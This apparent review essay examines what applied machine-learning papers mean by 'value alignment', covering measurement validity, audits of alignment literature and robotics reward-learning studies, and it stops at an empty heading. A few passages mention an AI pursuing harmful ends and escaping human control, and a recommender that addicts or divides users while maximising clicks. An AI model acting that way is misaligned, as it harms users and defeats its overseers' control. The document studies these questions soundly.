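# What applied machine learning papers mean when they claim value alignment

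## What the words mean, and the steps from a score to an ethical claim

Value alignment is the aim of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in keeping with what people hold important. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers for *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that research on the topic took off around 2015. The phrase now appears in work on robots, control systems, recommendation engines and chatbots. Applied papers in these fields often support the claim of alignment with a number, such as how close a robot's learned objective comes to a person's, how much more a recommender earns from advertising without annoying its users, or how often people pick one chatbot's answers over another's.

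"Value-aligned" is an ethical description, but a score is only a measurement. Whether the score supports the description depends on what the paper means by "value" and on a chain of inferences that it may not state.

### Three senses of "value"

"Value" has an ethical sense, an economic sense and a technical one. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) takes the first two from the anthropologist David Graeber. In the ethical sense, usually in the plural, "values" are people's ideas of what is good or proper in human life. In the economic sense, "value" is how strongly people desire a thing, judged by what they would give up to get it, which in practice is usually money. In the technical sense, used in machine learning, a "value" is an algorithm's estimate of how much reward it can expect to collect from a given position onwards.

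One product can involve all three senses of "value". Someone using a video service at eleven at night might value being fit to look after her children in the morning. Another half-hour of her viewing is worth a few pence to the company. The recommendation algorithm gives the next clip a value of 3.2, which is its estimate of the clicks and minutes that will follow. Engineers could truthfully report that the system maximises value, in the economic and technical senses, but that would not tell readers how well it serves what the viewer cares about.

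The technical sense comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It needs a reward function, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines as a rule that returns a single number for taking a given action in a given state. The program then searches for a policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, that makes the expected sum of those numbers as large as possible. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the sum in a form that amounts to this:

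V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here R is the reward function, s and a are the state and the action at each moment, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. V is the value of starting in state s₀ and following the policy from there.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a parcel and loses 1 for every minute on the way. A four-minute route by road then has a value of 6, a two-minute route across a playground has a value of 8, and the robot crosses the playground. If the designer also deducts 5 points for crossing the playground, that route's value drops to 3 and the robot takes the road. The algorithm does the same arithmetic both times. The designer had to decide beforehand whether 5 points is the right penalty for disturbing children, and the formula gives no basis for that decision.

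Because of this technical usage, even the full phrase "value alignment" can have nothing to do with ethics or any person's values. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024) uses it as the name of a procedure applied after a program has learned a policy from stored data and before it continues learning from live experience. The procedure holds fixed the program's reward estimates for the actions its policy already favours, and lowers any other estimate that exceeds them. This usage is harmless in a paper about calibrating estimates, because no reader will draw a moral from it, but it would do harm in a paper that used such a result to support a conclusion about people.

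Much alignment research tries to connect the senses using revealed preference theory from economics, which holds that an observer can work out what people want from what they choose. As Smart and colleagues explain, researchers who use this theory encode people's revealed preferences in a reward function and train a system to maximise it. This approach makes assumptions that cannot be verified mathematically: that choices reveal preferences, that preferences represent values adequately, and that one function can capture them all.

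### Values, goals and preferences

McKinlay and colleagues found that alignment papers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and proposed separating them by how general they are. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, built on that hierarchy to design a questionnaire on how aligned a system seems to its users. On their account, a value is something a person considers desirable across situations; it guides her choices and has more or less weight than her other values. A goal is a concrete end she pursues in a particular setting to serve one or more values. A preference ranks one option above another, given her goals and values.

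Their opening example shows how an assistant can act on one of a person's values and still go against her goal and her preference. While a teacher is away, a digital assistant answers her correspondence. A student writes to ask for more time on a thesis after a family emergency. The teacher values consistency and has refused such requests before, so the assistant politely refuses this one in her name. She would have granted it, because she also values care for her students, and in an emergency this severe that matters more to her than consistency. Her goal would have been to help the student through a bad month, and her preference in this case was to say yes.

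The assistant had a good record of her preferences but no way to infer her values from it. Two different people could have made the same refusals: one who puts consistency above everything, and one who puts it above care only until the trouble is serious enough. The assistant cannot tell them apart from past cases if none of those cases was serious enough. McKinlay and colleagues make a related point about goals, that someone who inspects a goal will not necessarily be able to see which values led to it. So a system can match every recorded preference and still act against the person's values on the next occasion. This is the main reason for distinguishing the words, though preferences are often the best available evidence of a person's values.

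### Turning an idea into a number

Nobody can observe value alignment directly, and the same is true of depression and intelligence. Psychologists call such a thing a construct. Researchers who say they measure a construct have to infer it from things they can observe, such as answers to questions. In *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a 2025 guide, Stefana, Damiani and colleagues ask developers to write an explicit operational definition before they write any questions, so that they don't drift towards a neighbouring idea. The procedure that turns the construct into a number is its operationalisation. Very often it relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

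Depression is a good example because researchers have long worked on measuring it. The PHQ-9 questionnaire asks about nine symptoms over the past two weeks. Respondents score each symptom from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), which gives a total between 0 and 27, and clinicians read 20 or more as severe depression. Depression is the construct, and the total score is its operationalisation.

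Such a total is reliable if it gives consistent results when nothing relevant has changed. *Linking alcohol-involved sexual assault to negative emotional outcomes* reports that when people took the PHQ-9 twice, 48 hours apart, their two scores correlated at 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and 0 would be none. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example of an unreliable score. A statistical model that rated New York teachers by their pupils' test results gave one experienced teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though he had surely not changed that much.

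A reliable score can still measure the wrong construct. A questionnaire that asked nine times, in different words, whether the respondent had slept badly would give consistent scores, but they would measure insomnia even if the questionnaire was meant to measure something else. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is always a matter of degree and that the case for it has to come from several kinds of evidence.

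A measure has content validity if it covers all of the construct and nothing else. The nine questions of the PHQ-9 match the criteria for major depressive disorder in the DSM-IV, the fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, as *Differentiating pain-related distress from depression in people with persistent musculoskeletal pain* notes. They therefore cover the construct well for anyone who accepts the manual's definition. Some constructs have no accepted definition. People understand fairness, for example, in several conflicting ways, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that researchers who measure it must at least state which one they mean. Value alignment also seems to lack an accepted definition.

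Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. For example, the PHQ-9 correlates at 0.73 with the depression questions in a general health survey. But two measures can also agree because they share a fault. Scores that predict crime from arrest records will agree with one another whether or not arrests reflect crimes. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that agreement counts only when there is a substantive account of why the measures capture the intended property.

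Discriminant validity is evidence that a score is not measuring something else, and it can be weak even for a well-studied instrument. In *Improving recognition of common mental health disorders in Cambodia*, a validation study, the PHQ-9 correlated at 0.799 with a broad checklist of psychological symptoms and at 0.798 with an anxiety questionnaire. High correlations are expected because depressed people are often anxious too, but they make it hard to tell from the PHQ-9 total alone how far it reflects depression in particular and how far general distress. A measure of alignment could similarly pick up trust or enjoyment, since a user may trust a capable system and enjoy working with it while it pursues ends that she would reject.

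A known-groups test checks whether a measure separates cases that are known to differ. Boateng, Neilands and colleagues (2018), in *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, applied one to a scale of household water insecurity in Kenya and found that, as expected, homes with *E. coli* in their drinking water scored higher. The PHQ-9 has passed a stricter version, in which mental health professionals first interviewed people to establish who was depressed. According to *Assessing anxiety among adolescents in Hong Kong*, a cut-off of 10 correctly identified 88 per cent of the people with depression and 88 per cent of those without it.

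Finally, predictive validity is how well a score predicts an outcome that should follow from the construct but isn't part of the measure. If the PHQ-9 measures depression, people with high totals today should on average miss more work over the coming months. The predictive accuracy that machine learning papers usually report is different. It measures how well a model predicts the quantity it was trained to predict, so it can be high even when that quantity is a bad proxy for the construct.

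### Four steps

With these terms in hand it is possible to write out the argument that a claim of value alignment makes. It has four premises:

1. The system scores better on some measure.
2. The score tracks what named people value.
3. This holds outside the test.
4. Serving those values is justified, given everyone affected.

The claim that a system scores better and the claim that the score tracks what people value need separate evidence. The first needs ordinary experimental care and a measure reliable enough that the gain is larger than the noise. The second is a claim of construct validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how the second can fail even when the first holds. The measure may cover only the part of performance that the AI makes easier, or it may reward something irrelevant, such as fluent and wordy answers. The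 scores then rise, although the ability they were supposed to measure may not have changed. The second claim also has to name the people whose values it refers to, because a score can't track the values of people in general without tracking those of some people in particular.

Jacobs and Wallach retell a case from Obermeyer and colleagues that shows how much can go wrong at this point. American health systems used software to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. The software selected patients by their predicted future costs, on the assumptions that those with the greatest needs would benefit most and that costs were a proxy for needs. Forecasting costs is a well-defined task that a model can do well. But Black patients had far lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, so better forecasts would still have understated Black patients' needs. In the one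 model that Obermeyer's team analysed, only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black.

Whether a result holds outside the test is a separate question, because validity depends on how a test is used. Researchers in Cambodia therefore had to check a depression questionnaire that others had already validated elsewhere. AI systems can face conditions very different from those in the test, and Hegemann and colleagues observe that agents will act in situations no study can realistically cover. What people want also changes. McKinlay and colleagues imagine a social media user who at first wants entertainment and later wants to protect her mental health, so a recommender that once suited her no longer does.

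The last premise is of a different kind. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* points out that statistical fit cannot settle what a measure ought to represent. Fit is even less able to settle whose values should prevail. The alignment literature calls this the normative problem, as opposed to the technical problem of getting a system to follow chosen values. In an example from McKinlay and colleagues, a provider could improve a system and earn more by gathering more data, but its users want privacy. The two problems are hard to separate in practice, because a researcher who decides whom to survey has already partly decided whose values count.

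Doubts about the individual premises accumulate. A reader who gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, provided the earlier ones are, should give only about a 41 per cent chance that all four are true. If any premise is false, the argument no longer supports the claim, though this does not prove that the system is bad.

An argument can succeed at one step and fail at the next, as an invented case shows. A care home tries out software for planning staff rounds, which the supplier says is aligned with the residents' value of privacy. The measure is how often staff enter a bedroom unasked. During a month's trial in one wing, the count falls from six entries a day to two, well beyond the usual variation, so the software does score better. But the software needed fewer visits because the supplier had put a camera in every bedroom. The manager learns from the residents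 that most of them mind the camera more than they minded the visits, so their privacy has got worse even though the score has improved.

Suppose instead that there are no cameras and the count still falls. Residents confirm that unrequested visits were what bothered them, and those with the fewest visits feel their privacy is most secure, so the score tracks what these residents value. But the claim was true only of the trial wing in summer, where residents could walk and call for help. In the dementia wing, during a winter when influenza is circulating, the software schedules as many entries as the staff ever made.

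Finally, even if the result holds in every wing all year round, fewer entries also mean that a resident who falls at night may lie on the floor for longer before anyone comes. The residents most likely to fall are a minority, and several were too ill to be interviewed. Counting bedroom entries more carefully will not show whether protecting most residents' privacy is worth that risk. The home would have to debate this with the residents at risk, or with whoever speaks for them, and it might reasonably decide either way.

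## How often alignment papers say what they mean by values

A paper has to say which values and which people it means before anyone can check whether a score tracks what those people value. Three teams have reviewed parts of the alignment literature for this, and all three found that vague or missing definitions are common. The one precise figure is that 79 per cent of papers don't say what they mean by values. That figure is less reliable than it looks, and it comes almost entirely from research connected with language models.

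### An audit of 94 papers

Smart and colleagues studied which theory of human values alignment papers rely on, including papers that never state one. They picked four influential papers, each with more than 1,000 citations, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them and dealt with value alignment. They sorted these by citation count, removed those that used the phrase "value alignment" only in passing, and kept 94. Two members of the team read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, choosing between two options or "not applicable" for each question.

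Their first list of questions did not ask whether a paper defines values, because they had assumed that papers on value alignment would discuss them. They added the question after a first round of reading, when they saw how few did. They reported that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Like McKinlay and colleagues, they found many papers that used "values" and "preferences" interchangeably.

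The audit found that 90 per cent of the papers treated values as measurable. Typically, a language model wrote two answers to the same prompt, and a person or another language model picked the one that better met the researchers' criteria. The audit also found that 82 per cent of the papers used preferences in place of values, a substitution many philosophers reject, while 9 per cent started from principles. It classed 87 per cent as using utility maximisation, which includes maximising expected reward. In 91 per cent, the paper named no particular group whose values the system should follow.

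Papers can do better on that last point with little effort. In one of the four influential papers, a 2022 study of how to train language models to follow instructions, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI stated that their procedure aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values. That statement doesn't define values, but it identifies whose judgement the results reflect and avoids a claim the data could not have supported.

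### How far to trust the percentages

Smart and colleagues started from four papers, all about learning from human feedback or building language assistants. A paper about a warehouse robot or a video recommender could enter the sample only if it cited one of those four. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about robotics, control and recommendation, where papers also claim value alignment.

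The choice of starting papers also makes some of the results unsurprising. Their main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Using this technique involves using preferences and maximising a utility, so papers that cite the founding work on it were bound to show a lot of both. Smart and colleagues say the 87 per cent is unsurprising for this reason.

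The technique does not prevent researchers from defining values, so it does not explain why the definitions are missing. The selection of papers may even have made definitions look more common than they are, because the team discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and those are presumably the least likely to define it.

A more serious doubt is whether the annotators could tell a definition when they saw one. On the question of whether a paper defines value, pairs of annotators gave the same answer 75.1 per cent of the time. That sounds respectable, but the corresponding Cohen's kappa was only 0.221. Kappa measures how much better two people agree than they would by chance:

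κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is low here, despite 75.1 per cent agreement, because two annotators could agree on most papers without reading them. If each answered "no definition" at random 79 per cent of the time and "definition" otherwise, both would say "no definition" for 0.79 × 0.79, or 62.4 per cent, of the papers and "definition" for 0.21 × 0.21, or 4.4 per cent. They would therefore agree on 66.8 per cent of the papers by chance. The real annotators did 8.3 percentage points better, out of a possible 33.2, which gives a kappa of 0.25. The published figure is slightly different because it averages over four pairs of annotators.

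Kappa was low partly because the answers were lopsided. When almost every paper falls into one category, chance agreement is high and a few disagreements lower kappa a lot. Lopsidedness doesn't explain all of it, though, because kappa would have been about 0.76 if the annotators had agreed on 92 per cent of the papers with the same lopsided answers.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) showed that 92 per cent agreement is achievable in this kind of work. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, they audited 11 alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. They defined each score in advance, tried the scheme on two benchmarks and tightened the wording. Two trained coders from outside the team then made 88 judgements, with a kappa of 0.85. Kappa fell to 0.577 on whether a benchmark tests how a model handles unclear requests,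 because the coders struggled to separate benchmarks that measure this from those where it merely comes up. Smart and colleagues' question has a similar difficulty. A paper that says its assistant should be helpful and honest has arguably described its values, but a stricter reader could say that it has only named them.

Agreement varied a good deal across the other questions:

| Finding by Smart and colleagues | Share of papers | Agreement | Kappa |
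|---|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Names no group whose values are meant | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Describes values without social context | 66% | 52.8% | 0.24 |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |

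The findings in the last two rows deserve little weight because the annotators disagreed about nearly half the papers. The audit's text gives average agreement as around 85 per cent, but the 15 figures in its table average about 70 per cent.

Smart and colleagues also report two numbers that can't both be right. They write that only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of human raters, and that 77 per cent of the papers that used human raters did not. If 29 papers gave the number, the share that left it out could be at most 69 per cent, even if all 94 had used raters. The 29 may be a count of annotators' answers instead of papers, since there were two sets of answers for each paper and the chart captions describe the results as "aggregated across all raters". The exact share is unknown, and kappa for this question was only 0.056.

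The 79 per cent may also be a share of the annotators' answers, because the team settled some disagreements by discussion but left others unresolved. In that case, a rough calculation from the agreement rate suggests that both annotators found no definition in about 67 per cent of the papers, both found one in about 8 per cent, and they disagreed on the rest. The share of papers that fail to explain what they mean by values is then about two thirds if only one annotator has to find a definition, and about nine tenths if both do. A majority fail by either standard, which is enough to support the audit's main conclusion about this part of the literature.

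### What two other reviews add

McKinlay and colleagues drew on a wider range of research. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for computer science papers in English up to November 2023 and found 734. After screening these and adding papers from their bibliographies, they had 172. They labelled passages by topic in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172 and grouped the labels into themes, then did the same for the full text of 85. One person did all the labelling and grouping, so there is no measure of how far a second reader would have agreed.

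The reviewers complain that when papers define value alignment at all, the definitions are "diverse and often shallow". Some papers treat it as coordinating the objective functions of a person and a machine. Others offer a broad goal but no guidance on how to reach it. One defines it through preferences over norms, which the reviewers found very different from the rest. They also name three papers that give no definition.

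Their review cannot show how common this is, however, because it included only papers that defined value alignment in some way. They counted a proposed method as an indirect definition, since a method implies what its authors would accept as success. A paper could therefore be included without saying what value alignment is, but papers with neither a definition nor a method were excluded without being counted.

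Another exclusion rule matters more for applied work. The review left out papers that used "value" only to mean a metric or a function's output, which made sense for a review of ethical values. Its first search returned 535 papers, and 162 remained after a check of titles and abstracts that applied this rule among others. Some of the 373 excluded papers presumably had nothing to do with AI ethics, but others may have used the language of value alignment for a purely technical or commercial result. The review doesn't report how many did, so we can't use it to estimate how often the phrase has no ethical content. The full coding also left out papers about a single value such as fairness, where one might expect more precise definitions.

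McKinlay and colleagues propose defining value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. In the first stage, people express their values, reconcile them with those of others and work out what those values require in a particular setting. The system then acts on the result. In the second stage, called calibration, people and systems check whether they still agree and correct what has gone wrong. The process can return to the first stage at any time, for instance when someone notices that the designers forgot a group of users.

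This definition allows for changes in people's values, but it is hard to use as a standard. A hospital could consult its patients every month and adjust its software each time, and the software might still serve them badly. The definition describes an ongoing process but includes no threshold for counting the software as aligned, so researchers who adopt it still have to choose a measure and defend it.

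The most recent of the three reviews, *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), covers research on language technology. Dönmez and Falenska took 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers, and filtered them by keyword and topic down to 790. Three master's students in computational linguistics then read the titles and abstracts and picked out 281 papers on text systems that dealt with the social side of alignment. The students also labelled what each paper was trying to align, such as safety or cultural fit. The most common label was "underspecified", which they used when the abstract did not make this clear.

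Some of those papers may explain what they mean after the abstract, so the label probably overstates the problem. But Dönmez and Falenska also closely read all the papers that dealt with values, morals or culture. On values, they cite seven papers that rely on an established social science instrument, such as a survey or psychological inventory, and twice as many that use "values" loosely for whatever the researchers could elicit or optimise. In this looser group, "values" could refer to written statements of principle, signals hidden in people's ratings, stakeholders' priorities, or patterns in a model's internal activity, so two papers could both report better value alignment without measuring the same thing.

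### Whether the field needs a definition

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that "alignment" is popular partly because it is vague. They borrow the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. It means a term with no fixed meaning, which can rally people who want different things because each of them gives it their own meaning. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values, but Kirk and colleagues found that some researchers took alignment to mean agreement with people's wants, intentions, stated preferences or idealised preferences, while others took it to mean avoiding suffering or preventing a distant catastrophe.

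To train a language model on human feedback, researchers must decide which qualities to ask about, write instructions for the raters, and hire particular people to do the rating. These decisions give "alignment" a definite meaning in that project, even if the paper leaves it vague. Kirk and colleagues warn that the views of one company and a few of its contractors could then be mistaken for the values of humanity.

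Kirk and colleagues suggest that researchers report whether they asked raters about quality in general or about named traits, and whether they defined the terms or left raters to interpret them. When OpenAI researchers collected ratings of summaries, for instance, they asked which summary was best but explained at length what makes a summary good. Anthropic's researchers named helpfulness and harmlessness as the traits they cared about but mostly let the raters decide what the words meant. In the most extreme case that Kirk and colleagues found, Liu and colleagues asked raters how much an edited answer improved on the original in its alignment with human values, but did not tell them which values to consider.

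Letting raters interpret a term for themselves can be sensible, particularly when a researcher wants to learn how people's views differ. But the only definitions in the study are then the raters' own, so readers need to know who the raters were. Smart and colleagues' figures, though unreliable on this point, suggest that many papers do not even say how many raters there were.

Some alignment researchers reply that they can make progress without settling what human values are, and Smart and colleagues quote two examples. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their method would work with any ethical outlook, given enough human feedback. Burns and colleagues argued in 2023 that nobody needs to solve the hard philosophical questions before aligning a very capable AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. Kirk and colleagues concede part of this. They cite an eighteenth-century Polish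 dictionary whose entry for "horse" says that everyone can see what a horse is, and they expect people to disagree far more about borderline cases than about extremes. Raters can know, for example, that an assistant should not help someone commit murder without having a theory of value.

The reply is a good defence of research on methods. Suppose a team invents a faster way for a program to learn any ranking of options that people give it. The program will learn a ranking based on kindness as readily as one based on cost, so the team can show that it is faster without defining values. But because the method works for any ranking, they can't call the resulting system value-aligned. That depends on where the ranking came from, which their experiments don't test.

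McKinlay and colleagues also found that researchers usually tested their methods on scenarios they had made up themselves, with no common baseline, which made it hard to compare approaches. They suspect this is partly because, without a shared definition, researchers can't tell whether a scenario from another paper fits their own idea of value alignment. Individual teams can still make progress, but it is harder for them to build on each other's results.

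One definition that everybody accepts may be unrealistic. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that "alignment" has several fairly definite meanings, which reflect different worries about AI. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does what its developers intend. Others ask whether it makes society worse, and a third group asks whether it might pursue harmful ends and escape human control. An intervention can help with one of these worries and make another worse. For example, a model that makes fewer factual errors spreads less misinformation, but researchers who fear a takeover may worry about anything that makes models more competent.

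Jha and colleagues consider the objection that such conflicts are rare in practice. They accept that some projects, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve several aims at once, but say they have seen no good published argument that the aims are compatible in general. They don't show that conflicts are frequent either, and leave that for others to measure. But even one conflict makes the word "aligned" on its own uninformative about a particular system. For example, a recommender that maximises clicks as its designers intended is aligned in the first of these senses, but misaligned in the second if it also makes its users addicted or divides them politically.

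## Robotics: alignment as recovering a person's reward function

Robotics has a definition of value alignment that is exact enough to compute with. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes alignment as a game in which a person and a robot share one reward function that only the person knows. The robot's success is measured by how much reward it collects under that function. Papers that adopt this definition avoid the vagueness that the reviewers found in research on language models, but they still have to show that people have such a function and that a robot can find it.

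### A game with one reward function

The game builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with letting a robot infer a person's reward function this way and adopt it as its own. First, a robot that watched someone get her morning coffee might learn to get coffee for itself instead of for her. Second, the method assumes that she acts as efficiently as she would alone, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee would slow down, explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare supplies.

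In the cooperative version, the person knows her reward function from the start, and the robot has only a probability for each function she might have. On every turn both of them see the state of the world, both act, and each sees what the other did. Her function then determines the reward for both. The robot learns about the function from her actions, using Bayes' rule:

P(function | action) ∝ P(action | function) × P(function)

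When the person acts, the robot raises the probability of reward functions under which that action was likely and lowers the probability of the others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best joint strategy depends only on the current state and these probabilities, so the robot can discard the rest of the history.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Suppose the robot knows that the person makes two staples only if θ is below 1/3. If she makes two staples, the robot rules out every θ above 1/3 and acts on the average of the remaining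 values, 1/6. At that average, 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot makes staples.

When θ = 0.49, the person has a reason to teach the robot. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each item, worth 1. But after seeing two staples, the robot would make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas after seeing one of each it would make the mixed batch, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own work but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, so a robot that assumes she is maximising the value of her own output will misread her preferences.

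In the experiment, a program stood in for the person in a navigation task on a grid, with 500 randomly drawn sets of reward weights. The robot did better on three measures when the program gave instructive demonstrations than when it went straight for the highest reward. The measures were the reward lost by acting on the robot's estimate, the difference between the behaviour produced by the estimated and true rewards, and the distance between those rewards. But the measures agreed poorly, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.47, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.23. So even though the researchers knew the true function exactly, their assessment of how close the robot had come to it depended a good deal on the measure they used.

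### A simulated kitchen

The following year, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) said it would show that alignment is possible "not just in theory, but also in practice". The evidence came from ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. A person has a recipe in mind but can't or won't tell the robot which one. Both can chop and slice, but only the robot can toast bread or purée tomatoes. They earn a reward only if they complete the intended dish.

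In one scenario, a person wants soup, but the robot initially assigns a high probability to salad. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. If the robot assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, it learns too little from this. If it assumes she chooses her actions partly to inform it, it takes the wait as a sign that she doesn't want salad, and they make the soup.

There was no cook and no physical robot. An equation generated the person's actions, making better actions more likely than worse ones, with a number β that set how reliably she chose well. Fisac and colleagues then calculated the chance of success with four possible recipes:

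| Simulated person | Standard inverse reinforcement learning | Cooperative version |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Fairly reliable (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The paper's text highlights the rise from 46 to 97 per cent. With the noisiest person, neither method did much better than picking one of the four recipes at random. Real cooks might behave like the person in any of these rows, or like none of them. The robot also had the advantage of a correct model of the person, because it interpreted her actions using the same equation that generated them.

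"In practice" is a fair description if it means a computer can solve the game for a person who makes mistakes, which was one of the paper's aims. Fisac and colleagues took their equation from cognitive science, where experiments with people support similar models of teaching. But their own results don't show that a robot can work out what an actual person wants. The robot also had to discover only which dish the person wanted, which McKinlay and colleagues would call a goal. Someone could want soup for different reasons, such as health, thrift or a sick child.

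### A driver's test for robots

A person who buys a robot can't watch it learn, and may want to check it afterwards. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, proposed a short "driver's test" that would pass aligned robots and fail the rest. They state plainly that they define values in the reinforcement learning sense, by a reward function. A robot is exactly aligned if its behaviour is the best possible under the person's function. It is approximately aligned, within a tolerance ε, if

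V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s

where V*(s) is the most reward anyone could expect from state s by her function, and V(s) is what the robot's behaviour would bring. If the best route from the kitchen is worth 6 to her and the robot's route is worth 5.5, the robot passes there with a tolerance of 0.5 or more. It has to pass in every other state too.

The tests assume that a reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose a robot weighs speed against distance from people. The person's weights are 1 for speed and 3 for distance, while the robot's are 1 and 2. The tester asks whether the robot would accept an option that gains 5 in speed and loses 2 in distance. The option scores 5 − 2 × 2 = +1 by the robot's weights and 5 − 3 × 2 = −1 by the person's. The robot accepts an option that she would refuse, so this one question is enough to show that their weights differ.

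Every robot whose weight on distance is below 2.5 fails the same question. A robot with weights (1, 2.6) passes, although the person's weight on distance is 3. The difference matters only if the robot will face a choice where the two weights lead to different decisions, such as an option that gains 11 in speed and loses 4 in distance. If it will, the tester adds that question. Otherwise, the robot behaves exactly as the person would like despite having different weights. A limited environment contains a limited number of choices that matter, so a short test can be conclusive.

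Brown and colleagues proved that exact verification is possible if the robot acts rationally, shares the person's features, and can report its weights, its rewards, its value estimates or its preferences between routes. In one small gridworld, where a robot had to reach a green square without entering water, two questions about its route preferences were enough. If the tester can only observe the robot's actions in chosen states, certainty is impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same state. The shortcuts they tried for this case sometimes passed misaligned robots.

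They also tested the idea in a driving simulator, where the tester had no written reward function and could only say which of two drives was better. A program with a hidden reward function stood in for the person. After it answered 100 such questions, the researchers discarded the redundant ones, and in one case the remaining six classified every candidate reward function correctly. The six questions were for the robot, so their number doesn't measure the person's workload. "Correctly" meant in agreement with the hidden function on more than 1,000 questions about driving, and the candidates shared its features by design.

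When people, in this case the researchers themselves, supplied the preferences, the best accuracy fell to 72 per cent, on a set chosen to be roughly balanced between aligned and misaligned candidates. The researchers counted a candidate as truly aligned if the drive it produced seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" in an appendix, because a reward function can produce one sensible drive and still go wrong in situations that the drive never reached. The pilot is therefore weak evidence either way about testing robots against real people's preferences.

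### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

A robot could not work out a unique reward function from a person's behaviour, even if she acted perfectly and it saw everything she did. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the founding paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), describes the whole set of reward functions that would explain a given pattern of behaviour. The set always includes a useless function that gives every outcome a value of zero, which makes whatever the person did as good as any other behaviour.

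The delivery robot from earlier illustrates the problem with more plausible reward functions. Before any penalty, its route by road was worth 6 points and its route across the playground 8. If it now watches a person make the delivery by road, any penalty above 2 points for crossing the playground explains her choice, so the robot could infer a penalty of 5 or 50. Then a flood adds eight minutes to the road route, and each minute subtracts a point. With a penalty of 5, the playground is worth 3 and the road −2, so the robot crosses the playground among the children. With a penalty of 50, it still takes the road. The person might also have avoided the playground because of a dog, in which case neither penalty describes what she cares about.

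Under Brown and colleagues' definition, a robot is aligned if its behaviour is best by the person's reward function, so some of this ambiguity doesn't matter. Before the flood, robots with penalties of 5 and 50 are both exactly aligned with her, but that verdict covers only the pre-flood environment. Brown and colleagues also prove that testing a robot in two specially built environments could approximately verify its alignment across every environment with the same states and reward function. To use this result, a tester would have to be able to build any environment and find out everything the robot would do in it.

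*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) shows that, under certain assumptions about how the person's choices vary, an observer can narrow the range of possible reward functions by watching her in several environments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that if the person is noisily rational, as in ChefWorld, the remaining ambiguity matters little as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned. But none of the standard models, including this one, can guarantee good behaviour once the environment changes. The ambiguity may be harmless for a robot that only has to copy a task, but it weakens a claim to have found out what someone values.

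### What the person has to be like

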